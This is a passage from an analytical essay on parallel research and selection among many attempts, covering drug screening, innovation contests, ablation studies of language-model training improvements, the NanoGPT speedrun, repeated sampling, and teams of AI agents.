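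In a normal distribution, or bell curve, each further standard deviation above the average makes attempts rarer by a larger factor than the last. Going from 10 to 100 attempts therefore adds almost a full standard deviation, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.6. Even ten billion attempts would reach only about 6.4, according to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which also gives a simple upper limit:

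expected gain ≤ √(2 · ln n) standard deviations

To double this limit, a laboratory has to raise the number of attempts to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. If progress in each round is proportional to the gain from selection, λ is 0.21 between 10 and 100 attempts and only 0.07 between 1,000 and 10,000.

Selection works much better if the distribution has a heavier tail, where exceptional attempts are more common. In the exponential distribution, each further standard deviation of quality makes attempts 2.7 times rarer, however good they already are, so every tenfold increase in attempts improves the best one by the same 2.3 standard deviations. In the power law used here, the share of attempts with a quality above x is 1/x³, so the best attempt gets about twice as good with every eightfold increase in attempts. This corresponds to a constant λ of about a third.

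Nobody knows which of these distributions describes research ideas. A small share of patents accounts for most of the value of patents, which suggests a heavy tail, but monetary value may be distributed less equally than technical quality. Some measures of quality also have a maximum. For example, a model can't answer more than 100% of questions correctly, so extra attempts eventually stop improving the best score.

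A small gain in quality can still be worth a lot if only an exceptional attempt is useful. Suppose one molecule in a million would make a good drug. Testing 10,000 random molecules gives a 1% chance of finding at least one, and testing 100,000 gives a 9.5% chance. The chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of tests until success becomes likely.

As with parallel routes, extra attempts help less if they tend to succeed or fail together. If quality is normally distributed and every pair of attempts has a correlation of 0.5, the gain is √(1 − 0.5), or about 71%, of the gain in the table.

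### Imperfect judging

So far, the laboratory has always been able to tell which attempt is best. In practice, it has to rely on a test that is sometimes wrong. Let ρ be the correlation between test scores and true quality, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one. If both are normally distributed, an attempt that scores s standard deviations above average is on average only ρ · s standard deviations better. Therefore

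expected true gain = ρ × expected gain with a perfect test

The best of 1,000 attempts scores about 3.24 standard deviations above average. If ρ is 0.5, its true quality is about 1.62 standard deviations above average, and the rest of its score is luck. If a slightly better test raises ρ to 0.6, the best of 200 attempts has a true quality about 1.65 standard deviations above average. The better test therefore improves the result about as much as making five times as many attempts.

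Better tests are worth even more in larger searches. Judging 10,000 attempts with a test at ρ = 0.6 gives about the same result as judging 300,000 with one at ρ = 0.5.

Repeating a test and averaging the results can raise ρ if the errors are random. When the random error varies as much as true quality does, one test has a ρ of 0.71, and the average of four has a ρ of 0.89. Repetition doesn't help when the test consistently measures the wrong thing.

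The formula is too optimistic if the errors have a heavier tail than true quality. In a very large search, the highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, and the winner may be hardly better than average.

### Screening molecules for drugs

Drug companies began using best-of-n selection on a very large scale in the 1990s. Most of their searches start with a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Researchers test a collection of molecules, called a library, to find hits, which are molecules that act on the target. A lead is a hit promising enough to develop further.

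Two technologies increased the number of attempts. High-throughput screening uses robots and miniature tests to examine large libraries of molecules quickly. Combinatorial chemistry makes many related molecules by attaching different chemical groups to a common skeleton, as *Thinking Outside the Bug* explains. With 20 groups for each of three positions on a skeleton, chemists can make 8,000 different molecules.

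In the late 1980s, companies typically tested about 75,000 molecules a year in each screen, according to *Team building and leadership in the successful implementation of automation*. In the early 1990s, testing 250,000 molecules still took two years at the best available rate of 2,500 a week, according to *Engineering biology and automation*. Most large companies that use high-throughput screening now have libraries of 0.5 to 4 million molecules. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules per year, and that high-throughput screening cut the cost of testing a library tenfold.

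Yet between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. Jack Scannell and colleagues described this trend in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarizes. They called it Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. In a later essay, Scannell puts the total fall at roughly a hundredfold.

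The fall doesn't prove that screening failed. It might have been even steeper without screening, because several other things changed. Much of the cost of a new drug comes from candidates that fail, often in clinical trials, and faster screening doesn't make those trials cheaper. Regulators also ask for more evidence than they did in 1950. Each successful drug makes the next one less valuable, since a new treatment for stomach ulcers, for example, has to compete with the good ones doctors already prescribe.

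The statistics of selection make the result less surprising. Suppose companies go from testing 1,000 molecules to testing 800,000. If quality is normally distributed, the expected gain rises from 3.2 to 4.8 standard deviations, a 1.5-fold increase from 800 times as many molecules. If ρ also falls from 0.6 to 0.4, for example because a fast test on an isolated protein replaces a slower test on animals, the entire improvement disappears.

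### The search for new antibiotics

Antibiotics are a clear case. In 1995, scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium, which gave drug companies a list of possible new targets. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 bacterial genes and ran 70 high-throughput screens over seven years. GSK found that 160 of the targets were essential to the bacteria, according to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*. Only 16 of the 70 screens produced hits, and only five produced leads.

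AstraZeneca ran 65 antibacterial screens between 2001 and 2010, according to *Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance*. Vallance (2014) compares GSK's results with Pfizer's and with the industry average across all diseases.

| | Screens | Leads | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSK, antibacterials | 70 | 5 | 7% |
| Pfizer, antibacterials | 62 | 4 | 6.5% |
| Industry average, all diseases | | | 80% |

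One possible reason is that the tests were poor predictors of whether a molecule would work as a drug. GSK mostly tested whether a molecule blocked an isolated enzyme, but a molecule that blocks the enzyme may be unable to enter a living bacterium. This is especially common with Gram-negative bacteria, which have an extra outer membrane. A molecule that gets in must also be safe for patients at the high doses antibiotics require.

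The type of test can't be the whole explanation, because Pfizer used both enzyme tests and tests on whole bacteria, and its success rate was no better. The libraries may also have been unsuitable. If a library contains no molecule that could become an antibiotic, even a perfect test won't find one.

Earlier researchers had a better source of compounds to screen. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) explains that nearly all antibiotics in use today are compounds discovered between the 1940s and the 1960s, or derivatives of them. Most came from screening actinomycetes, a group of soil bacteria that make antibiotics themselves. Researchers eventually gave up this method because new classes of antibiotics had become too hard to find among all the known ones. Duplication thus slowed them even when nobody else was working on the same problem, because they kept finding what others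 had found decades earlier.

### Better tests or more molecules

Scannell and Bosley built a mathematical model to compare the value of better tests with that of testing more molecules. They define a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its results and the final outcome, which is the ρ of the selection formula. In the model, a company tests many candidates and develops only those that score above a threshold. The more candidates it can test, the higher it can set the threshold.

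Over much of the range they studied, raising ρ by 0.1 did more to increase the share of selected candidates that would succeed than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases, a change of 0.1 could offset a hundredfold change in the number tested. When ρ was very low, testing more candidates hardly helped. They repeated the analysis with non-normal distributions and often found similar results.

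Several weak tests in a row worked much less well than one good test. Scannell and Bosley considered a case in which one candidate in ten is good and each test passes the top tenth. With a single test at ρ = 0.9, a company had to screen 14 candidates to find each good one. It had to screen 33 with two tests at ρ = 0.7, and 70 with three at ρ = 0.6. A second test could even make the selection worse if it mostly repeated the first test's errors.

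Scannell and Bosley also propose an explanation for Eroom's law. A good test for a disease soon leads to good treatments, so companies have less reason to keep working on that disease. They move on to diseases with worse tests, and the average ρ falls. Scannell and Bosley note that drug approvals began to rise around 2012, and think this reflects better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes.

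Scannell and Bosley's claim that results depend heavily on ρ follows from the statistics of selection under fairly ordinary assumptions. Their claim that ρ has fallen across the industry is weaker. It is a hypothesis, and it is hard to test because nobody can give thousands of untested molecules to patients to find out how well the laboratory predicted their effects. They say themselves that estimates of ρ will be educated guesses at best. The difficulty of measuring ρ may be one reason companies invested so much in throughput, which is easy to measure.

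AI laboratories face a similar choice when they test ideas on small models before using them in large ones. Small experiments are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them, but their results may not reliably predict what works at full size. If slightly larger experiments raise ρ from 0.5 to 0.6, running 200 of them is about as useful as running 1,000 of the smaller ones.

### What screening has found

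Screening has nevertheless produced many drugs. Of 58 drugs approved between 1991 and 2008 with known starting leads, 19 came from high-throughput screening, according to *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery*. This share is impressive because companies only began screening on this scale in the early 1990s, and developing a drug often takes ten years or more. The figure shows that screening can find useful molecules, but not how much a company gains by making its library ten times larger. Counting only approved drugs also leaves out the screens that found nothing.

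Evidence on much larger libraries comes from virtual screening. In a method called docking, a computer program estimates how well each molecule in a library would fit into a protein. Chemists then make and test only some of the best-scoring ones. *G protein-coupled receptors* describes a well-known example in which Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor. They found 81 new types of active molecule, with a hit rate of 24%. Molecules with worse docking scores were less likely to be active.

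*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, published in 2026, compared a library of 7 million molecules with one of 2.6 billion, about 370 times as large. The larger library contained about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its best ones bound to the receptor more strongly in the laboratory. Some of them activated or suppressed the receptor, which no hit from the smaller library measurably did. However, the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, too few for a reliable comparison.

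*Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites several studies that also suggest that larger libraries give higher hit rates and more potent molecules. This fits Scannell and Bosley's model, in which a larger search helps when the test is good enough. It also fits the statistics of selection. If docking scores were normally distributed, a library 370 times as large would raise the best score only from about 5.2 to 6.2 standard deviations above average, but it would contain 370 times as many molecules above any fixed score, which helps chemists who want many good candidates.

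These results concern only the start of drug development. A molecule that binds strongly to a protein may still be toxic or fail to help patients, so a high hit rate in docking doesn't mean that many of the hits will become approved drugs. Suppliers now offer close to 100 billion molecules, and docking all of them is expensive. Newer programs save a lot of computation by working in several rounds. They dock some of the molecules, use the results to predict which others are promising, and dock those next.

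DNA-encoded libraries allow researchers to test up to a billion real molecules in one mixture. Each molecule carries a DNA barcode, so researchers can pull out the molecules that stick to a protein and identify them by reading their barcodes. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, many apparent hits fail when chemists remake them without the DNA. Some had stuck to the protein only with the help of the barcode, and others bind without changing what the protein does. The method allows an enormous number of attempts, but the test is less reliable.

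### Contests with many entrants

In an innovation contest, an organizer announces a problem and rewards the best solution. In 1418, for example, officials in Florence invited anyone to propose a way to build the dome of the city's cathedral. They received more than a dozen designs and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

A contest uses best-of-n selection, but the entrants decide how hard to try. Adding entrants raises the chance of an exceptional solution, but it also lowers each entrant's chance of winning and so gives them less reason to make an effort. In some economic models, the ideal number of entrants is two.

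*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and a computer scored their programs for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the competitors into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who all got the same problems and competed mainly with each other. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of a room and a problem.

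The rooms differed in size largely because some people who signed up didn't appear. Since this had nothing to do with the problems, Boudreau and colleagues could compare larger and smaller rooms working on the same problem, after adjusting for the competitors' skill. The table shows how many points each additional competitor added or took away, compared with an average score of about 283.

| Problems | Average score | Best score |
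|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| From one field, such as geometry | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Combining several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Adding competitors lowered the average score for both types of problem, which suggests that people tried less hard. Across all problems, the effect on the best score was too small to distinguish from zero, so the extra chances of an exceptional solution roughly made up for the lost effort.

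Adding competitors made even the best score worse on problems from one field, which usually had a standard solution. It improved the best score on problems that combined several fields and had no obvious approach. One of these asked for the probability that a basketball team would score, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

The improvement of 2.2 points is uncertain because it is the sum of two estimates with standard errors of 2.4 and 3.1. The difference between the two types of problem is statistically clearer. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors, so the results don't show what would happen with a thousand.

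A later study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, covered 2,775 people in 755 TopCoder contests. Most did worse when they had more competitors, but the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* offers an explanation. With more entrants, the best rival is likely to be better, so a strong competitor has to try harder to win.

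AI agents need not lose motivation in a large group, so a laboratory that gives many of them the same problem should benefit from extra attempts without a loss of effort. Extra attempts would still help less on problems with a standard method, because a second agent that uses the same method adds little.

### Machine-learning competitions and the Netflix Prize

In 2006, the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own software. According to Boudreau and colleagues, 5,169 individuals and teams submitted entries.

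After a year, the leading team had improved accuracy by 8.4%. After two years, the best improvement was 9.4%, and no one passed 10% until June 2009. Thousands of people competed, and most of the progress came in the first year. This alone doesn't show that the competitors hindered each other, since the easiest improvements probably came first.

The winning Netflix Prize team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, was a merger of three leading teams, and its entry combined the predictions of hundreds of models rather than being simply the best of 5,169 separate attempts. Its closest rival, The Ensemble, was a merger of more than 30 teams. Both improved accuracy by 10.06%, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it had submitted about 20 minutes earlier. Merging makes use of findings from several teams that would be discarded if only the best attempt were kept.

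Netflix showed teams their scores on one set of hidden ratings but used a second set to decide the winner. Otherwise, a team could have submitted many slightly different entries and won with one that happened to fit the first set. Luck becomes a bigger problem as the number of entries grows. If 5,000 entries were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest would still be about 3.7 standard deviations above average.

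Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, uses a similar system. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred of its competitions and found little evidence that competitors had fitted their entries to the visible scores at the expense of the final ones. The visible scores were therefore a good guide to the final ranking in most of these competitions, which makes machine learning better suited to best-of-n selection than drug discovery, where the final result may take ten years.

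A score can predict the final ranking well and still be a poor measure of what the organizer needs. Netflix adopted two of the methods behind the 8.4% improvement but never used the full winning entry. The company decided the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and by then it was moving from renting DVDs to streaming, where predicting ratings mattered less.

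## Whether separately found improvements add up

A laboratory that keeps only its best attempt discards whatever it found in the others. If its teams have worked on different problems, it would rather use all their improvements together. Parallel research delivers its full benefit only if improvements that people found separately still help when combined.

Suppose two changes each cut the cost of training a model by 10%. If they work independently, the first lowers the cost from 100 to 90, and the second takes 10% off the remaining 90, which leaves 81. Together they should save 19%, and ten such changes should save 65%. Real pairs of changes can save more or less than this.

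| How the two changes combine | Cost with both | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 81 | 19% |
| With partial overlap | 86 | 14% |
| With complete overlap | 90 | 10% |
| In conflict | 95 | 5% |
| With reinforcement | 72 | 28% |

Changes overlap when they fix the same weakness. Two teams that find overlapping changes have partly duplicated each other's work, even if the changes look nothing alike. Changes conflict when using both saves less than using the better one alone, and they reinforce each other when one makes the other more useful.

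### Adding changes and removing them

Researchers can measure what a change contributes by adding it to the old model or by removing it from the new one (an ablation). The two methods give the same result only if the changes are independent.

Suppose the old model takes 160 hours to train, either change alone cuts this to 150, and both together cut it to 100. Adding one change to the old model saves about 6% of the training time, while removing one from the new model makes training take 50% longer. Multiplying the two ablation results suggests that the new model trains 2.25 times as fast as the old one, but the true figure is 1.6.

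*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a real case of this kind. Its method for finding which parts of a language model produce a given behavior makes three changes to an older method. Adding just one of these changes to the older method helped less, and less consistently, than removing one from the finished method hurt.

Overlap causes the opposite error. If two changes do the same job, removing either one costs nothing, and an ablation suggests that neither matters.

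A well-known early success was *Rainbow* (2018), in which Hessel and colleagues combined six improvements to one method for learning Atari video games. The combination beat any single improvement on its own. When they removed the six one at a time, two mattered most and two others made little difference to the typical score.

Results were less encouraging for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) recounts that Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to it under matched conditions in 2021 and found that almost none reliably beat the original.

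Paudel and Sheshappanavar studied a contest OpenAI held in spring 2026. Competitors had ten minutes on eight H100 chips to train a language model that fit into 16 megabytes. Entries that stored each parameter in 6 bits scored 0.130 better on average than entries that didn't, and entries that averaged their parameters over training scored 0.123 better. These differences add up to 0.253, but the best verified score improved by only 0.166 over the whole contest. Strong entries tended to use both techniques, so the average difference for each technique also reflects the other. Most such differences were smaller among competitive entries.

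### Where algorithmic progress came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations to find which inventions reduced the computation needed to train language models. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

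| Modern component | Computation needed without it |
|---|---|
| Normalizing (rescaling) the numbers that enter each layer instead of those that leave it | 1.87 times |
| The training rule AdamW, a version of Adam, instead of plain gradient steps | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of encoding word positions | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function | 1.17 times |
| A simpler normalization formula | 1.09 times |
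| A newer schedule for the size of the steps | less than 1.05 times |

They then reversed all the changes in the table at once, except the training rule, to approximate the original Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate results gave a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55 times for the modern model, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. Including the earlier move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer raised the predicted gain to 21.7 times and the measured gain to 7.9 times.

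The "sub-multiplicative" gains that Gundlach and colleagues report may come from components reinforcing each other, although the term suggests overlap. The gains were measured by ablation, which exaggerates the total when there is reinforcement, as in the 160-hour example. Gundlach and colleagues' own explanation fits reinforcement too. They compare the old components to a Model T engine, which might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. If this is right, a researcher who added only one newer component to the 2017 design might have seen hardly any benefit and given up on it.

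The size of the discrepancy is uncertain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55.

Improvements can also interact with the amount of computing power, so that their gains depend on scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one loss. To reach a lower loss, which took the LSTM about 100 times more computation than the first, it needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. The gains from the other modern components showed almost no trend with scale.

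Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By extending their curves to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, they accounted for a factor of 3,360. Measured logarithmically, 88% of this factor came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

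The extrapolation is fragile, because changing the gap between the two curves' slopes by 25% in either direction can put the total anywhere from 485 to about 36,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the earlier estimate, found little sign that new algorithms change how performance improves with scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a lab that tests thousands of ideas in parallel on small models could miss the few that matter most in large ones.

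### Testing combinations directly

The best way to measure interactions is to train models with many combinations of changes. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, did this for five published changes to a small language model. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each from two different random starting points.

Four of the five changes lowered the loss on average. Mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token, lowered it by 0.098, though these models also had about three times as many total parameters. Muon lowered it by 0.051, a partial switch to a network design called Gated DeltaNet by 0.037, and extra normalization by 0.019. The model with all five changes was the best of those tested.

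The gains mostly, but not exactly, added up. Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without Gated DeltaNet and by 0.038 with it, so their gains overlap. Extra normalization lowered it by about 0.008 without mixture-of-experts layers and by 0.031 with them, so these two changes reinforce each other. These figures assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible, because 16 combinations are too few to measure those interactions separately. The fifth change, a gate on part of the network, lowered the loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the original model, but made no clear difference on average in the combinations.

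How improvements combine can depend on the network design. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports that two refinements of Muon partly add up on standard Transformers but not on Gated DeltaNet.

Improvements added up less well in a smaller experiment. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32j* (2026) describes five changes that had each lowered the loss of a 163-million-parameter model. The separate reductions added up to 0.224, but all five changes together lowered the loss by only 0.087, slightly less than the best one had alone. Leaving one out increased the reduction to 0.114, which suggests that it conflicted with at least one of the others. But each combination had only one run, and the omitted change had such a small effect on its own that the effect may have been due to chance.

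### Retests of faster training rules

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to AdamW, the usual training rule for language models, and often report that theirs is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) retested ten alternatives, carefully tuning the settings of each and of AdamW. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters.

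Many of the larger claimed speedups come from comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. Tuning only the learning rate made a widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast, so an optimizer that is twice as fast as the untuned recipe may be no faster than the tuned one.

Later studies found more lasting gains when they changed something else as well:

- Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, adjusted the settings to each model's size. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared.
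- Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, held the overall size of each parameter matrix fixed during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's advantage over AdamW from about 10% to between 20% and 30%.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) also found that SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters. The early doubts about Muon at large scale therefore seem to have come partly from the settings used with it.

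Muon also needs efficient code. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) found that all its small models learned more from the same amount of data when trained with Muon than with AdamW. But the study used a basic version of the code, in which Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. Given equal time, AdamW did 3% to 7% better on language.

An improvement to one stage of training may not survive the next. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough training data, AdamW models overtake Muon models after fine-tuning. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports a case in which improvements to two stages reinforced each other. Among models trained on a lot of data, fine-tuning with Muon instead of AdamW raised scores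 on a set of math problems from 30.8% to 33.8% if Muon had also been used in the earlier training, but lowered them from 27.8% to 26.4% if AdamW had been used.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun shows how improvements build on each other. The times and changes below come from *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). The last column is a judgment based on what each change does.

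| Record | Minutes | Main change | Needed an earlier record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | starting point | |
| 2 | 31.4 | better step size, newer position encoding | no |
| 3 | 24.9 | Muon | no |
| 4 | 22.3 | improvements to Muon | yes, record 3 |
| 5 | 15.2 | several changes to the network | no |
| 6 | 13.1 | dividing Muon's calculations among the chips | yes, record 3 |
| 7 | 12.0 | newer version of the software library | no |
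| 8 | 10.8 | separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens | no |
| 9 | 8.2 | extra connections between layers, other changes | mostly no |
| 10 | 7.8 | less precise numbers in some calculations | no |

Muon made training 1.26 times as fast. Records 4 and 6 together sped it up by a further factor of 1.30. Both refined Muon, so nobody could have found them before Muon.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a later period, when the record fell from nearly three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Some of the improvements again depended on Muon. A more accurate version of its central calculation saved about a second, and a faster program for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose saved another. Other improvements were unrelated to Muon, such as starting every training example at the beginning of a document, which saved about three seconds, and loading the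 data in the background, which saved 1.5.

The record times alone can't show how the improvements interact. Each new record keeps nearly all the earlier changes, so the successive speedups always multiply to the total, whether or not each change would have helped on its own. To find out, someone would have to add the changes separately to the original program, as Trammell proposes, or remove them from the latest one.

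Some components have turned out to conflict on a separate track of the competition, where contestants can change only the training rule and its settings and try to use as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes entries by AI agents that had accumulated many components. Removing components one at a time and readjusting some settings saved about 20 of nearly 3,000 steps, because some components were making the result worse. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of the main track.

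Some improvements from the same track also overlap. Holding the size of the parameter matrices constant, which had helped Muon in larger models, cut the number of steps from 5,625 to 4,875 with AdamW. With Muon, the number stayed at 3,325, though it would have fallen to about 2,900 if the gains were independent.

Improvements developed elsewhere often fail when added to such a highly tuned program. According to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), one record-setting team tried a couple of dozen changes, including published ones, and most made the result worse. The program narrowly missed the target with a published variant of attention (the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones) until the team redesigned the variant.

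### Which improvements had to wait

Teams can find independent improvements in a single round, but when improvements build on each other, the longest chain sets the minimum number of rounds.

A long list of refinements doesn't necessarily require a long sequence of steps. The more accurate calculation and the faster matrix program both needed Muon, but neither needed the other, so two teams could have worked on them at the same time once Muon existed. An invention and ten refinements that depend only on it take two rounds of work, whereas ten improvements that each build on the last take ten.

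Changes that reinforce each other can also cause delays, even when neither strictly depends on the other. If two changes help only as a pair, teams that test one change at a time will reject both. A laboratory could avoid the problem by testing pairs from the start, but that would take many more experiments.

### The cost of merging

With n changes there are n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact, so the 84 techniques in OpenAI's contest form 3,486 pairs. Testing every combination requires far more tests, because each additional change doubles the number. Five changes have 32 combinations and 20 have about a million.

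In a carefully designed experiment, one training run can provide information about many pairs. Sengupta's 16 combinations covered ten pairs. But estimating every pair's interaction for n changes takes at least 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 combinations, which is 211 for 20 changes and 3,571 for 84. Interactions also tend to be smaller than the gains themselves, so they take more repeated runs to detect. Each combination may need its own settings too, as the retests of training rules showed.

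Laboratories can accept a less thorough check. They can add changes to the current best model one at a time and keep those that help, which takes only 20 tests for 20 changes, but the tests must run in sequence. They can also merge changes in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds. The fastest of these methods is to combine all 20 changes at once and then remove each one separately to see which do harm. This takes 21 runs in two rounds, but it can miss overlapping changes and conflicts that only appear when several changes are removed together.

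## Many samples and many agents from language models

When every worker tries to solve the whole problem alone, their work doesn't need to be merged. Researchers call this repeated sampling when the workers are copies of a language model. A user asks the model the same question many times and looks for a correct one among the answers, which differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.

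### Independent attempts

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k answers is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The coverage of a set of problems is the share of them for which at least one sampled answer is right. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems right half the time, 30 once in 100 attempts, 20 once in 10,000 attempts, and 10 never. Coverage is then about 20% with one sample per problem, 43% with ten, 59% with a hundred, 72% with a thousand and 83% with 10,000. It keeps rising because each tenfold increase in samples lets the model solve more of the harder problems.

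Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found curves like this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). One model fixed 15.9% of the software faults in a standard test when it had one attempt at each, and 56% when it had 250.

Independent attempts at a hard problem parallelize almost perfectly when there is a reliable way to recognize the answer. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a single copy needs 10,000 attempts on average. A thousand copies working at once need about 10.5 rounds, which makes them about 950 times as fast. Adding copies stops helping once there are many more than 10,000, because the search takes at least as long as one attempt.

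Someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. One method is to take the most common answer. This works for a problem that the model gets right half the time. But if the model gets a problem right once in 100 attempts and gives some wrong answer more often, drawing more samples makes the most common answer more likely to be wrong.

Another method is to check each answer. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts,

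share that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

The number of samples, k, doesn't appear in this formula. If p is one in 10,000 and f is one in 1,000, then 10,000 samples contain on average one right answer and ten wrong ones that pass the check. Picking at random from the answers that pass gives the right one about 9% of the time. With 100,000 samples, an average of ten right answers and a hundred wrong ones pass, so the chance is still about 9%, although coverage has risen from 63% to almost 100%.

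Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested repeated sampling on mathematical questions. The share of questions that at least one sample answered correctly kept rising up to 10,000 samples. But when the final answer was chosen by voting or by a second model's scores, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

Many models now work as agents, and a single attempt can last for days, so a developer with a fixed budget of tokens has to choose between one long session and several short ones. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by Kaiyuan Liu and colleagues, who let coding agents work for up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster than independent sampling at first, but fell behind it as the sessions grew longer. Several short sessions could therefore beat one long session on the same budget.

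### Teams on a fixed budget

Agents in a team can divide the work and tell each other what they find, but every message uses tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when this is worthwhile, using 260 combinations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks, and teams of up to four agents. They allowed a single agent as many steps as a whole team, so that teams could not do better just by doing more work.

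There were four kinds of team. In one, the members worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the others, the members debated each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change from that rate for the worst and best kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
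| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line work | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The financial tasks were easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while another followed regulatory news and a third looked at the effects on operations. The Minecraft tasks were harder to divide. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up tokens that the team needed for thinking.

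Serial dependence may not be the only reason for the difference. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve. The single agent was above that level in Minecraft and below it in finance, and six sets of tasks are too few to separate the two explanations.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that correctly identifies the best form of organization for 87% of the combinations that were not used to fit it, but it explains only about 37% of the variation in the scores themselves. A simpler formula that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little.

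These results compare how well teams perform on a fixed budget, not how fast they work. Four agents that share one agent's budget and match its score may still finish much sooner. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams need 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well, but a laboratory that adds agents usually also adds budget, which makes the extra tokens easier to supply.

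*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes larger teams of agents that developed web applications. The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point total token use grew faster than the team. This also measures token use instead of speed, but it suggests that coordination was taking up a growing share of the work.

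### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

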